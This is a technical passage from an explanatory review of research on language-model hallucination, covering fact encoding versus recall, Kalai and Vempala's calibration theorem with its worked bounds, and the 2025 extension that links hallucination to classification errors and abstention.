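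Calderon and colleagues found that encoding stayed close to 100% in the best models even when they raised the pass mark to 0.99. This makes the high encoding figures more convincing, but it doesn't remove the difference between one pass and four.

A model may also store a fact strongly enough to complete a familiar passage but too weakly to answer a question without that passage. Davidson's team found a similar pattern when they trained eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer. With enough further training, they could usually do both.

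That would help explain why the popularity gap is small for encoding and large for recall. Nearly every fact passes the easier encoding test, so popular and rare facts can't differ much on it, while the harder recall test separates strongly stored facts from weakly stored ones. On this view, recall still fails partly because the model saw the fact too few times, and more exposure could fix it.

Success on multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact. A model guessing at random among four options would pass one of the study's questions only about 3% of the time, because it must be right in more than half of its attempts. But a model can also rule out options. The choices for the reversed question about Paterson were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question names Friends Again as the musicians' former band, so that option is easy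 to reject. A model that knew who founded the bands in the other two wrong options could find the answer without having learned about Paterson.

Models can also accept more than one answer as correct. Davidson's team trained models on an invented fact, then changed the fact and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. In tests on real pop charts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position in a nearby week. The models evidently had some relevant information, but not always enough to identify the right song.

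In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer as a hint. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers of two or more tokens. The researchers accept that such a correction alone doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. For example, a model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris from the letter P.

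They therefore compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The model was unlikely to produce either token on its own. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If a model always does this when it has stored the fact, and does so half the time otherwise, these figures imply stored knowledge in about 20% to 33% of cases. This crude estimate suggests that hints often reveal real knowledge, but also often just make guessing easier.

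A fact may also be stored in more than one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model can rely on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. A model might therefore have the fact in the parameters it uses to complete a passage but not in those it uses to answer a question. Its failure to answer would then be partly a failure of storage.

### How rare the facts were

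All the facts came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. The researchers looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could also measure encoding in small models. They removed a fact if a web search failed to confirm a single clear answer to any of its questions. The figure of 95% to 98% is therefore an estimate for well-documented facts, and it would be lower for a random sample of everything in a training corpus.

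Few, if any, of these facts are likely to have been singletons, because many websites copy or paraphrase Wikipedia and developers often include it in training data more than once. Calderon's team did not count how often each fact appeared, so this is not certain. But even the team's "rare" facts were about subjects with their own Wikipedia pages, and the team acknowledges that the results may not apply beyond this fairly prominent material.

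Storage still seems to be a serious limit for more obscure facts. In Li's tests, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Li also found that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the parameters used for each token explained 41%. This is what we would expect if space for storing facts mattered more than computation for recalling them.

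Recall plays some part even there, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on Li's obscure questions when it reasoned first. The tests by Davidson's team also suggest limits on both recall and storage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Lottery numbers, which get much less coverage, were not fully learned for any year.

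### What a wrong answer means

Kandpal's team and others usually took wrong answers about rare subjects to mean that the model had not learned the facts. That was probably right for many of the models they tested. Even on Wikipedia facts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to encode 57% of them and encoded but failed to recall 29%. In the largest models, recall failures were more common than encoding failures. With reasoning, they made up about three-quarters of the facts GPT-5 still got wrong, and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

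A low score on a closed-book test therefore no longer shows that a model needs more parameters or more data. To find out whether it does, a developer has to test the same fact in several ways, including with the text from which the model probably learned it. If the model can complete that text, better reasoning or training in recall may be enough. If it can't, the developer may need to add the fact to the training data, repeat it more often or let the model search for it.

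The result also shows that models can hallucinate about facts that were in their training data, as well as facts that were missing from it. When GPT-5 gave a wrong answer about a fact it could reproduce from context, missing training data could not have been the cause. The Good–Turing estimate covers only missing facts, so a model could make many such errors even if its singleton rate were zero. The study doesn't measure how often models would guess in normal use, because its prompts told them to reply only with an answer.

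## The 2023 theorem: a calibrated model must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must invent some of what it writes, even if it perfectly recalls everything it has read, because recall can't supply a fact that was never in the training data. They released the proof in November 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Their theorem sets a minimum rate of hallucination, which can be close to the singleton rate for a well-calibrated model with a large training set.

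### The setting

Kalai and Vempala made the setting as favourable to the model as they could, to rule out bad data and trick questions as causes of hallucination. The training set has n documents, drawn independently from a source that never changes. The documents contain no errors, and each has at most one "factoid", their word for an arbitrary, plausible-sounding piece of information that may be true or false, such as what someone had for lunch. The model writes documents without a prompt, though Kalai and Vempala note that a fixed prompt, such as "Document:", would make no difference.

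A factoid is a fact if the source has any chance of producing it, and a hallucination otherwise. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this definition has nothing to do with meaning. For a model that learned from a sample of Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as a fact and everything else counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the share of documents the model generates that contain a false factoid. Documents with no factoid count towards the total, both here and in the singleton rate. If one training document in ten contains a factoid, and half of those factoids appear nowhere else in the training data, the singleton rate is 5%, not 50%.

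The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on the design of today's models or on the fact that they generate text one token at a time. It does assume that the world is random. Chance first decides which factoids are true and how often each one appears in the source, and the algorithm then receives only the n documents. Without this assumption, a program with every fact already written into it would be a counterexample.

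### Calibration over facts instead of words

Most research on calibration in language models concerns the probabilities of individual tokens. Kalai and Vempala use trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, to explain why calibration at this level doesn't force a model to hallucinate. Trigram models are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly produce gibberish, which contains few plausible falsehoods.

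Kalai and Vempala instead define calibration over factoids, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each one. They then group the factoids that the model gives the same probability, z. The model is calibrated if the factoids in each group also have an average probability of z in the source.

The table shows a calibrated model in a tiny world with ten factoids, six of them true.

| Factoids | True? | Probability in the source | Probability in the model |
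|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 30% |
| B | Yes | 20% | 30% |
| C, D, E, F | Yes | 10% each | 5% each |
| G, H, I, J | No | 0% | 5% each |

A and B form one group, which averages 30% in the source, and the other eight form a second, which averages 5%. Both averages match the model's probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But 20% of its output is false because it treats C to F the same as G to J.

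Calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate, since a model that copied the source exactly would be calibrated and would never produce a falsehood. The theorem also requires that the model be unable to tell which unseen factoids are true.

To measure miscalibration, replace each factoid's probability in the source with its group's average, then compare the result with the model's probabilities:

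miscalibration = ½ Σ |group average − model's probability|.

The sum covers every factoid and lies between 0 and 1. If the model in the table gave A and B 35% each and the other eight 3.75% each, its miscalibration would be 0.10, because A and B would get ten percentage points too much in total and the others ten points too little. Real models rarely give two factoids exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala also allow each group to cover a range of probabilities.

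Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated over meanings as well as tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group those that meant the same thing. They checked whether the share of the most common answer matched how often that answer was correct. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

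Pretraining should correct a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because closing the gap lowers the loss. But as Nakkiran and colleagues explain, a model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons before answering often can't predict that distribution.

This test is closer to the theorem than the multiple-choice test of GPT-4, but it covers only the most likely answer to each question. The theorem requires calibration across everything a model might write without a prompt, including the vast number of unseen factoids, each with a tiny probability.

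### Sparse facts and regularity

The theorem needs two further assumptions about the factoids. The first is that facts are sparse, meaning false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. This is reasonable for lunches, because a person eats only one lunch a day but could have eaten many other dishes in many other places.

The factoids must also be regular, which means that the training data gives no clue about which unseen factoids are true. All unseen factoids must be equally likely to be facts and must have the same expected probability of appearing in the next document.

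Regularity is compatible with a long tail of rare facts. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, the true factoids are chosen at random, ranked in random order and assigned frequencies that follow a power law by rank. Some facts are then far more common than others, but nothing about an unseen factoid suggests whether it is common, rare or false.

### The bound

Under these assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

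hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The 99% refers to the random choice of world and training documents, not to the model's answers. Suppose there are a million training documents, the singleton rate is 0.5, miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million possible hallucinations for every fact. The minimum hallucination rate is then

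0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.47.

At least 47% of the documents that the model writes will contain a falsehood.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) describes the last two terms as negligible for realistic amounts of data. That is true of 7/√n, which falls from 7 percentage points for 10,000 documents to less than a hundredth of a point for ten billion.

The sparsity term doesn't shrink as the corpus grows, and it can be large. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so at 99% confidence the term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. Even if every document contained a birthday that appeared nowhere else, the theorem would guarantee a hallucination rate of only about 18% at that confidence level. At 90% confidence, the term falls to about 8 points. The theorem gives its strongest guarantees for factoids with many details that could be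 wrong, such as who ate what, where and when.

The bound also relies heavily on the assumption that unseen factoids have equal expected probabilities. If they are only equally likely to be true, Kalai and Vempala's proof gives a sparsity term that is n times larger. In the example with a million documents, that term would rise from 0.0003 to 300, and the bound would be useless.

Das and Srivastava proved a different bound that doesn't need this assumption and doesn't weaken as the corpus grows. However, the bound is roughly the missing mass divided by the number of possible facts. In a world with a million facts and a missing mass of 50%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only about 0.00005%. This shows that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, but gives almost no information about how often it does so.

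Kalai and Vempala also extend their theorem to several types of fact at once, each with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. A calibrated model might therefore have to invent many lunches but very few book titles. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunches appear exactly once, so about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes would be false.

### Why the bound holds

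The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate. If the singleton rate in a large sample is 50%, about half of new documents from the same source would contain a factoid missing from the training set.

A calibrated model must give unseen factoids about the same total probability as the source does. Calibration means that the model and the source agree on the total probability of each group of factoids that have equal probability in the model. If every group contained only seen factoids or only unseen ones, the model and the source would also agree on the total for all unseen factoids.

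Some groups may contain both seen and unseen factoids. The model divides such a group's probability evenly among its members, so some of the probability that belongs to unseen facts can go to seen ones. This could substantially reduce the total for unseen factoids only if a group combined many seen factoids with a few unseen ones that are common in the source. But under regularity, no algorithm can identify those few. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected loss is at most the number of seen factoids divided by the number of unseen ones, which is tiny when facts are sparse.

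Almost all of the probability the model gives to unseen factoids then goes to false ones. In the example, each unseen factoid has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the model has no basis for preferring the true ones. Whether it spreads this probability widely or concentrates it on a few guesses, on average at most about a millionth of it goes to facts.

These two steps reduce the bound by an average of at most twice the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations. To get a guarantee that holds 99% of the time, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, which multiplies this average by 150 and so produces the factor of 300. Markov's inequality is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible distribution around the average. For birthdays, the 99% guarantee subtracts 82 percentage points, but the average reduction would be only about half a point if the assumptions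 held exactly. The guarantee for birthdays is therefore weak mostly because of the method of proof.

### A model that only repeats its training text

A model that outputs random training documents never hallucinates in this setting, because the documents contain no errors. Such a model doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is badly miscalibrated.

Suppose again that the missing mass is 50%. The reciting model gives every unseen factoid a probability of zero, so they all belong to one group. That group has a total probability of 50% under the source and zero under the model. The seen factoids have a total probability of 50% under the source and 100% under the model.

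The model's miscalibration is therefore at least 0.5, the same as the missing mass. It would be higher only if the model also gave some groups of seen factoids too little probability. Subtracting 0.5 for miscalibration from a singleton rate of about 0.5 gives a minimum hallucination rate of zero.

The same calculation applies to models between these extremes. In the example with a million documents and a singleton rate of 0.5, a model that hallucinated only 10% of the time would have to be miscalibrated by at least 0.39. Post-training could create such a model, and Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Miao and Kearns later reduced hallucinations by deliberately making models miscalibrated.

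A low training loss, by contrast, does not force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its loss per document is at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits higher than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model needs 3,000 bits to encode a typical document, that is an increase of about 0.2%.

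Such a model would predict text almost as well as the original, but it would be severely miscalibrated, since real documents almost never consist of the word "yay". Ordinary pretraining would correct this, because giving "yay" less probability would lower the loss. The argument that pretraining leads to hallucination therefore depends on training removing this kind of miscalibration, not only on the loss being low.

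### Why the minimum can't be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models in general. They describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training data and calculates the singleton rate. To generate a document, it picks a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorised fact otherwise.

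This model's hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate, because the memorised facts are all true. The model is also well calibrated, because its miscalibration is no larger than the error in the Good–Turing estimate, which is very unlikely to exceed 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. If the singleton rate is 50% and facts are as sparse as in the earlier example, the lower bound and this upper bound together put the model's hallucination rate between about 48.5% and 50%.

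This algorithm would make a poor language model because it would mention a fact that appears once in the corpus as often as one that appears a thousand times, and it would not separate the more plausible unseen factoids from the rest. But it shows that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum hallucination rate.

A calibrated model can also hallucinate far more than the minimum. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but almost everything it writes is false. The singleton rate therefore can't be used to forecast how often a particular model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation, but found that the effects of the singleton rate and miscalibration varied greatly with the type of model and the data.

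### Facts seen once and facts never seen

The theorem uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to set a lower bound on the hallucination rate. It does not imply that models get those particular facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues, for example, conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a corpus, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but these need not be the same birthdays.

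Suppose a corpus contains a million birthday announcements, and 200,000 of them concern people it mentions nowhere else. A model could memorise all 200,000 dates, but their share of the corpus indicates how incomplete the corpus is. About one in five further announcements from the same source would concern someone new. A calibrated model would therefore give birthdays that aren't in the corpus in about one in five of its own announcements, and nearly all of those dates would be wrong.

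The algorithm that Kalai and Vempala used for their upper bound memorizes every singleton but still hallucinates at close to the singleton rate.

The singleton rate measures how much of the source is missing from the corpus, but singletons do not cause hallucinations. Deleting them would reduce the rate to zero and leave the model with fewer facts to learn from. Including every document twice would also reduce the rate to zero, without adding any information. After either change, the corpus would no longer be a random sample from the source, so its singleton rate would no longer measure what was missing.

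The theorem doesn't explain BLOOM's failures in the trivia experiments on facts that were in its training data, which were common. Kalai and Vempala write that they see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. They expect hallucinations about the kinds of fact that often appear only once, because a corpus is likely to be missing many others of the same kind.

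### Why arithmetic and most publications are exempt

Arithmetic is systematic, so it violates the regularity assumption. A calibrated model must still generate some inequalities that are not in its training corpus, such as 17 < 252,395, but they can all be true.

Kalai and Vempala compare writing a new inequality with inventing a book title. Either may be new to print, but people know that they can make up an inequality, as long as it is correct, but not a book. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models might learn the same distinction, which would let them generate new systematic facts without inventing arbitrary ones.

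Titles of real publications are arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala exempt them because most should appear several times in a large web corpus, apart from those published within the last day or so. Authors and institutions want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on the author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. If few titles appear only once, few should be missing from the corpus, and there is little statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent references.

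However, models did invent many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since larger models gave better references on the same topics. Kalai and Vempala also note that searching a database of facts could help even if the database contained only facts from the training data. It would make up for the model's poor memory of those facts.

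The exemption is based on reasoning about how publishing works, not on a count of references in a corpus. Developers filter web pages heavily before training, which may remove many of the lists and indexes that repeat each title. A full reference, with its authors, year and page numbers, also appears less often than the title alone.

### How well the assumptions fit real text

Kalai and Vempala reason that if hallucinations are unavoidable in such a clean setting, they should also occur in a messier one. This is plausible but not certain. They accept that some features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum rate.

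#### Related facts

Real facts often depend on one another. If a corpus records what someone had for lunch on Tuesday, any claim that they had something else must be false, so unseen factoids aren't all equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by assuming that no unseen factoid is more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen factoid, and that the same limit applies to expected probabilities. The sparsity term in the bound is then r times larger.

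For lunches, this makes little difference. If every lunch is equally likely to appear and the corpus covers half of them, r is only about 2. In the example with a million possible hallucinations per fact, the sparsity term would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

Patterns that help a model guess correctly are a bigger problem. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can confidently guess tomorrow's lunch, and r becomes enormous. Because r depends on the most guessable factoid, one predictable person could make the bound useless even if everyone else's lunches were arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala therefore leave such people out, but with real data it would be hard to know which facts to exclude.

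Facts can also overlap. Anyone who had a sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday has eaten there, but the theorem treats the two facts as separate factoids.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, examined what happens when some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They pointed out that under regularity, a language model could never tell a promising hypothesis from an arbitrary falsehood, which would make scientific discovery almost impossible. They therefore added a group of plausible candidates, called the frontier, each with a probability between α and β of being true.

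For statements on the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false output lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination on average. If the missing mass is also 50% and a calibrated model gives all of that probability to the frontier, its expected hallucination rate is 25%, half the rate the original theorem would imply.

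To test this idea, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to predict the chemical formulas of materials from their elements, structures and properties. They varied the share of training examples that were singletons from 0 to 100%, and tested the models on materials added to a public database after the models' original training data ended. The models got more formulas right as the share of singletons rose. The same was true when the models predicted changes to DNA sequences.

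When the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training examples, correct new formulas and hallucinations both became more common as the share of singletons rose. The modified theory predicts this, since both come from the probability a model assigns to things it hasn't seen.

The experiment shows that chemical formulas are partly guessable, so regularity does not hold for them. It is a less direct test of the link with singletons. A singleton in the materials data was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared once, and one combination can form several materials. A training set with more singletons also usually covers more combinations, which could itself help a model. The researchers repeated the test with the same number of combinations in every training set, and accuracy still rose with the share of singletons. But the setting differs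 from Kalai and Vempala's because the models were answering prompts and the researchers chose the singleton rates instead of drawing random samples.

#### Copies, changes and errors

Documents on the web aren't independent. Copies lower the singleton rate without reducing the number of missing facts, so they make the theorem's minimum hallucination rate too low.

The source also changes over time. A corpus that ends in June contains none of July's news. Its singleton rate estimates how much of any further text like June's would be new to the model, so it underestimates how much of July's text will be new.

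Real corpora contain errors, but Kalai and Vempala assume error-free data and a source that could produce every fact. They write that dropping both assumptions would complicate the notation without changing the results. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data to push hallucination rates above the theoretical minimum, because models can also repeat falsehoods from that data.

Errors can also distort the singleton rate. A mistyped date will often appear only once, so typing errors probably make a corpus look less complete than it is. A popular myth that appears thousands of times adds nothing to the singleton rate, although a model may repeat it often.

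## The 2025 extension: prompts and answers of "I don't know"

The 2023 theorem is about a model that writes documents without a prompt, which Das and Srivastava call a significant simplification. People mostly ask chatbots questions, and a chatbot can reply "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to cover prompts and "I don't know" replies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, published in *Nature*, with the same main theorems.

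The extension connects hallucination to the older and better understood problem of sorting examples into two classes. If a calibrated model can't distinguish valid statements from plausible false ones, it must generate some false ones. The result applies to facts missing from the training data and to rules the model is too weak to learn.

### The Is-It-Valid task

Every plausible text that a model could write is either valid or an error. For hallucination, an error is any plausible text that contains a falsehood. "I don't know" counts as valid, and the training data are assumed to contain only valid texts.

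The Is-It-Valid task is to label a text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL" or a wrong birthday.

Nobody trains a language model on this task, but any language model can serve as a classifier for it. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|errors|, where |errors| is the number of possible errors. This threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

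Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |valid|/|errors| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test texts that the classifier labels wrongly. δ is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the source.

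Suppose there are ten true statements, equally common in the source, and 1,000 false ones. The training data contains eight of the true statements, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 10%. It can't distinguish the other two from the false ones, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over 1,002 statements, at about 0.02% each. The threshold is 0.1%, so the classifier accepts those eight statements and rejects the rest.

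It misclassifies only the two unseen true statements, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. The eight accepted statements have a total probability of 80% under both the model and the source, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 2 × 10% − 1% = 19%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.96%.

The inequality holds because each mistake by the classifier corresponds to false output by the model. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|errors|. The test includes the same error with probability 1/(2|errors|), so the error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

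When the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the source, a model with a small δ must give about 20% of its own probability to rejected texts. The valid ones among them can receive little of this, because the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|errors|, so the rest goes to errors.

For a calibrated model with many possible errors, generating valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it. Haupt (2025), in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, summarises this as "limits of classification mean limits of generation".

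The version with prompts works much the same way. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the errors in the test are wrong answers to those prompts. The term |valid|/|errors| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

### Why δ should be small after pretraining

Suppose the texts above the threshold have a total probability of 70% in the source but only 60% in the model, so δ is 0.10. Multiplying the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor s of about 1.56, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, raises the total for these texts to 70%.

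This adjustment also lowers the cross-entropy loss. If the texts have a total probability of P in the source and Q in the model, the change in loss is

ln(sQ + 1 − Q) − P ln s.

At s = 1, which changes nothing, the slope of this expression is Q − P, which has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some small change to s will reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training finds it. The incentive can be weak. In the example, correcting a δ of 0.10 reduces the loss by only about 0.02 per text, while the total loss on a long document can be in the thousands. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but the argument doesn't establish how close δ gets.

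A small δ is a weak kind of calibration, since it involves only one threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability meets this requirement, just as it meets the 2023 definition. Vempala has called this kind of calibration "a weak form of accuracy". The weak requirement makes the theorem stronger, because more models meet it. For the same set of texts, δ can't exceed the miscalibration in the 2023 theorem, which compares the model with the source at every level of probability.

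Kalai and colleagues point out that δ is easy to estimate. An auditor can take a sample of training texts and a sample of the model's output, and compare the share of each that is above the threshold. However, the auditor first needs to know the number of possible errors, which is easy to count for birthdays but not for essays.

### The Arbitrary Facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues define the Arbitrary Facts model to apply the inequality to facts with no pattern. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as the 365 days of the year. The correct one is chosen at random, independently of every other question. The source gives the correct answer with a probability that can differ between questions, and otherwise gives "I don't know". Some questions can be far more common than others.

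A singleton is now a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, not counting any times when the reply was "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a model with δ = 0 and, again with a probability of at least 99%,

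error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(number of wrong answers + 1) + 13/√N.

If the number of wrong answers varies between questions, the lower bound uses the smallest and the upper bound the largest.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of 0.01. The lower bound is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0.01 ≈ 0.17,

and the upper bound is

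0.20 − 0.0005 + 0.0013 ≈ 0.20.

The lower bound applies to every model with that δ. The upper bound holds for one particular algorithm, and other models can do much worse.

These figures depend on a lot of data. With a million examples, the term that contains N rises from 0.0146 to 0.118, and the minimum error rate falls to about 7%. With 100,000 examples, the term is 0.33, and the theorem no longer guarantees an error rate above zero.

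For large training sets, the result for birthdays is much stronger than the 2023 theorem. The small number of wrong dates lowers the new bound by about half a percentage point and the old one by 82 points at the same confidence level. Because the answers are independent of one another, a model's lucky and unlucky guesses average out across questions, so the proof doesn't require the very cautious step that weakened the older result.

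The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An answer missing from the training data can't affect training, so the proof can treat it as if it were picked at random after training ends. Suppose the classifier accepts 30 of the 365 dates for someone whose birthday is missing. It has a 335/365 chance of rejecting the correct date, and on average it accepts 30/365 of the wrong ones. These two error rates add up to 1 however many dates it accepts, so on average it mislabels half of the test items about that person.

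Twice the misclassification rate is therefore approximately at least the probability that the next example answers a question with no answer in the training data. This probability is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The averaging works because each unanswered question is rare. With 100 million examples, the training data will almost certainly contain an answer to any question that the source answers more than about once in 4 million examples.

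Like its 2023 counterpart, the algorithm behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training data and guesses at random when it has none. Unlike the 2023 version, it also outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does.

This algorithm shows why a corpus full of "I don't know" would not prevent hallucination. Its writers abstained when they lacked an answer, but a model may lack answers they had. If the corpus answers 90% of questions about a certain group of people, the algorithm also answers 90% of them, even when it has to guess.

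A model that answered only questions whose answers it had learned would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated, like the model that recites its training text. In the birthday example, its δ would be about 0.20.

### What the 20% refers to

Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that if 20% of birthday facts are seen once, at least 20% are hallucinated. The theorem counts mentions of birthdays, but "birthday facts" could also be read as different people's birthdays. The table compares two imaginary corpora in which every example states someone's birthday.

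| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| People mentioned once | 200 | 200 |
| People mentioned more often | 100, eight times each | 800, ten times each |
| Total people | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total training examples | 1,000 | 8,200 |
| Singletons as a share of people | 67% | 20% |
| Singletons as a share of examples (the singleton rate) | 20% | 2.4% |

In Corpus B, 20% of the people appear exactly once, but the singleton rate used in the theorem is only 2.4%. The summary's 20% corresponds to Corpus A, where two-thirds of the people appear only once. Both corpora are far too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, but the same proportions could occur in much larger ones.

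The predicted error rate is also a share of questions, not of people. It assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training data, so someone who appears eight times as often as another person in the source also appears eight times as often in questions. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate could be close to zero. If they ask about everyone in a country equally often, most questions may be about people the corpus never mentions, and the rate could be far above 20%.

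Kalai and colleagues assume that pretraining text consists of questions and answers with the same mix of topics as users' questions. They accept that this is unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. That is plausible for unfamiliar questions, but the celebrity example shows that it does not hold for every set of users.

The summary also requires δ to be small for birthday questions specifically. A model could give too much probability to answers above the threshold on one topic and too little on another, and still have an overall δ of zero. The rescaling argument rules this out only if training can adjust the probabilities for birthdays separately.

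### Models too weak for the pattern

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid task even when the training data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues consider all the classifiers that a family of models could produce, with any parameters and any threshold. If even the best of them often misclassifies answers, every calibrated model in the family must have a high error rate, provided that wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones.

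One example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. One prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind". The other is the same but starts with "He", and should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model can't distinguish them, however much training data it has. If it gives "her mind" a probability of 70% and "his mind" 30%, it is right 70% of the time after the first prompt and 30% after the second, for an average of 50%.

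With only one wrong answer, the general inequality is no use here. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate,

where C is the smallest number of choices for any question. The trigram model has C = 2 and a lowest possible misclassification rate of one-half, so its error rate must be at least one-half. There is no δ in this formula, because any probability that doesn't go to the right answer must go to a wrong one. The bound therefore applies to uncalibrated models as well.

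Letter counting is a more modern example. Asked in May 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI also made mistakes, with answers as high as 7. Models read text as tokens rather than individual letters, and may receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poor model for this task.

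A blog post called *Paper close reading* repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 counted correctly without reasoning. DeepSeek's default chat model still answered 3 without reasoning and the correct 1 with it. Reasoning did not help the DeepSeek model with Adam Kalai's birthday, and it invented a date either way. The theory predicts this difference, because a model can work out a letter count but not a birthday it doesn't know. The DeepSeek model said it didn't know when the prompt gave it that option.

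Other causes of misclassification also lead to errors in a model's answers. A model may fail on a prompt unlike its training text, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, or on a problem that requires too much computation to solve, such as breaking a code.

### Objections to the reduction

*Paper close reading* covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 version. Its author worries that the reduction is trivial, because anyone can make a classifier by putting a threshold on a model's probabilities. He or she also doubts that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations, and asks how the theory accounts for a model's limited capacity.

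The reduction is simple, and its proof takes less than a page. But it doesn't require the facts to be random, and the result about poor models covers limited capacity. The theory gives no way to tell how much each cause contributes. When GPT-5 can complete a Wikipedia passage but can't answer a question about the same fact, the theory can classify the failure as a misclassification without explaining it.

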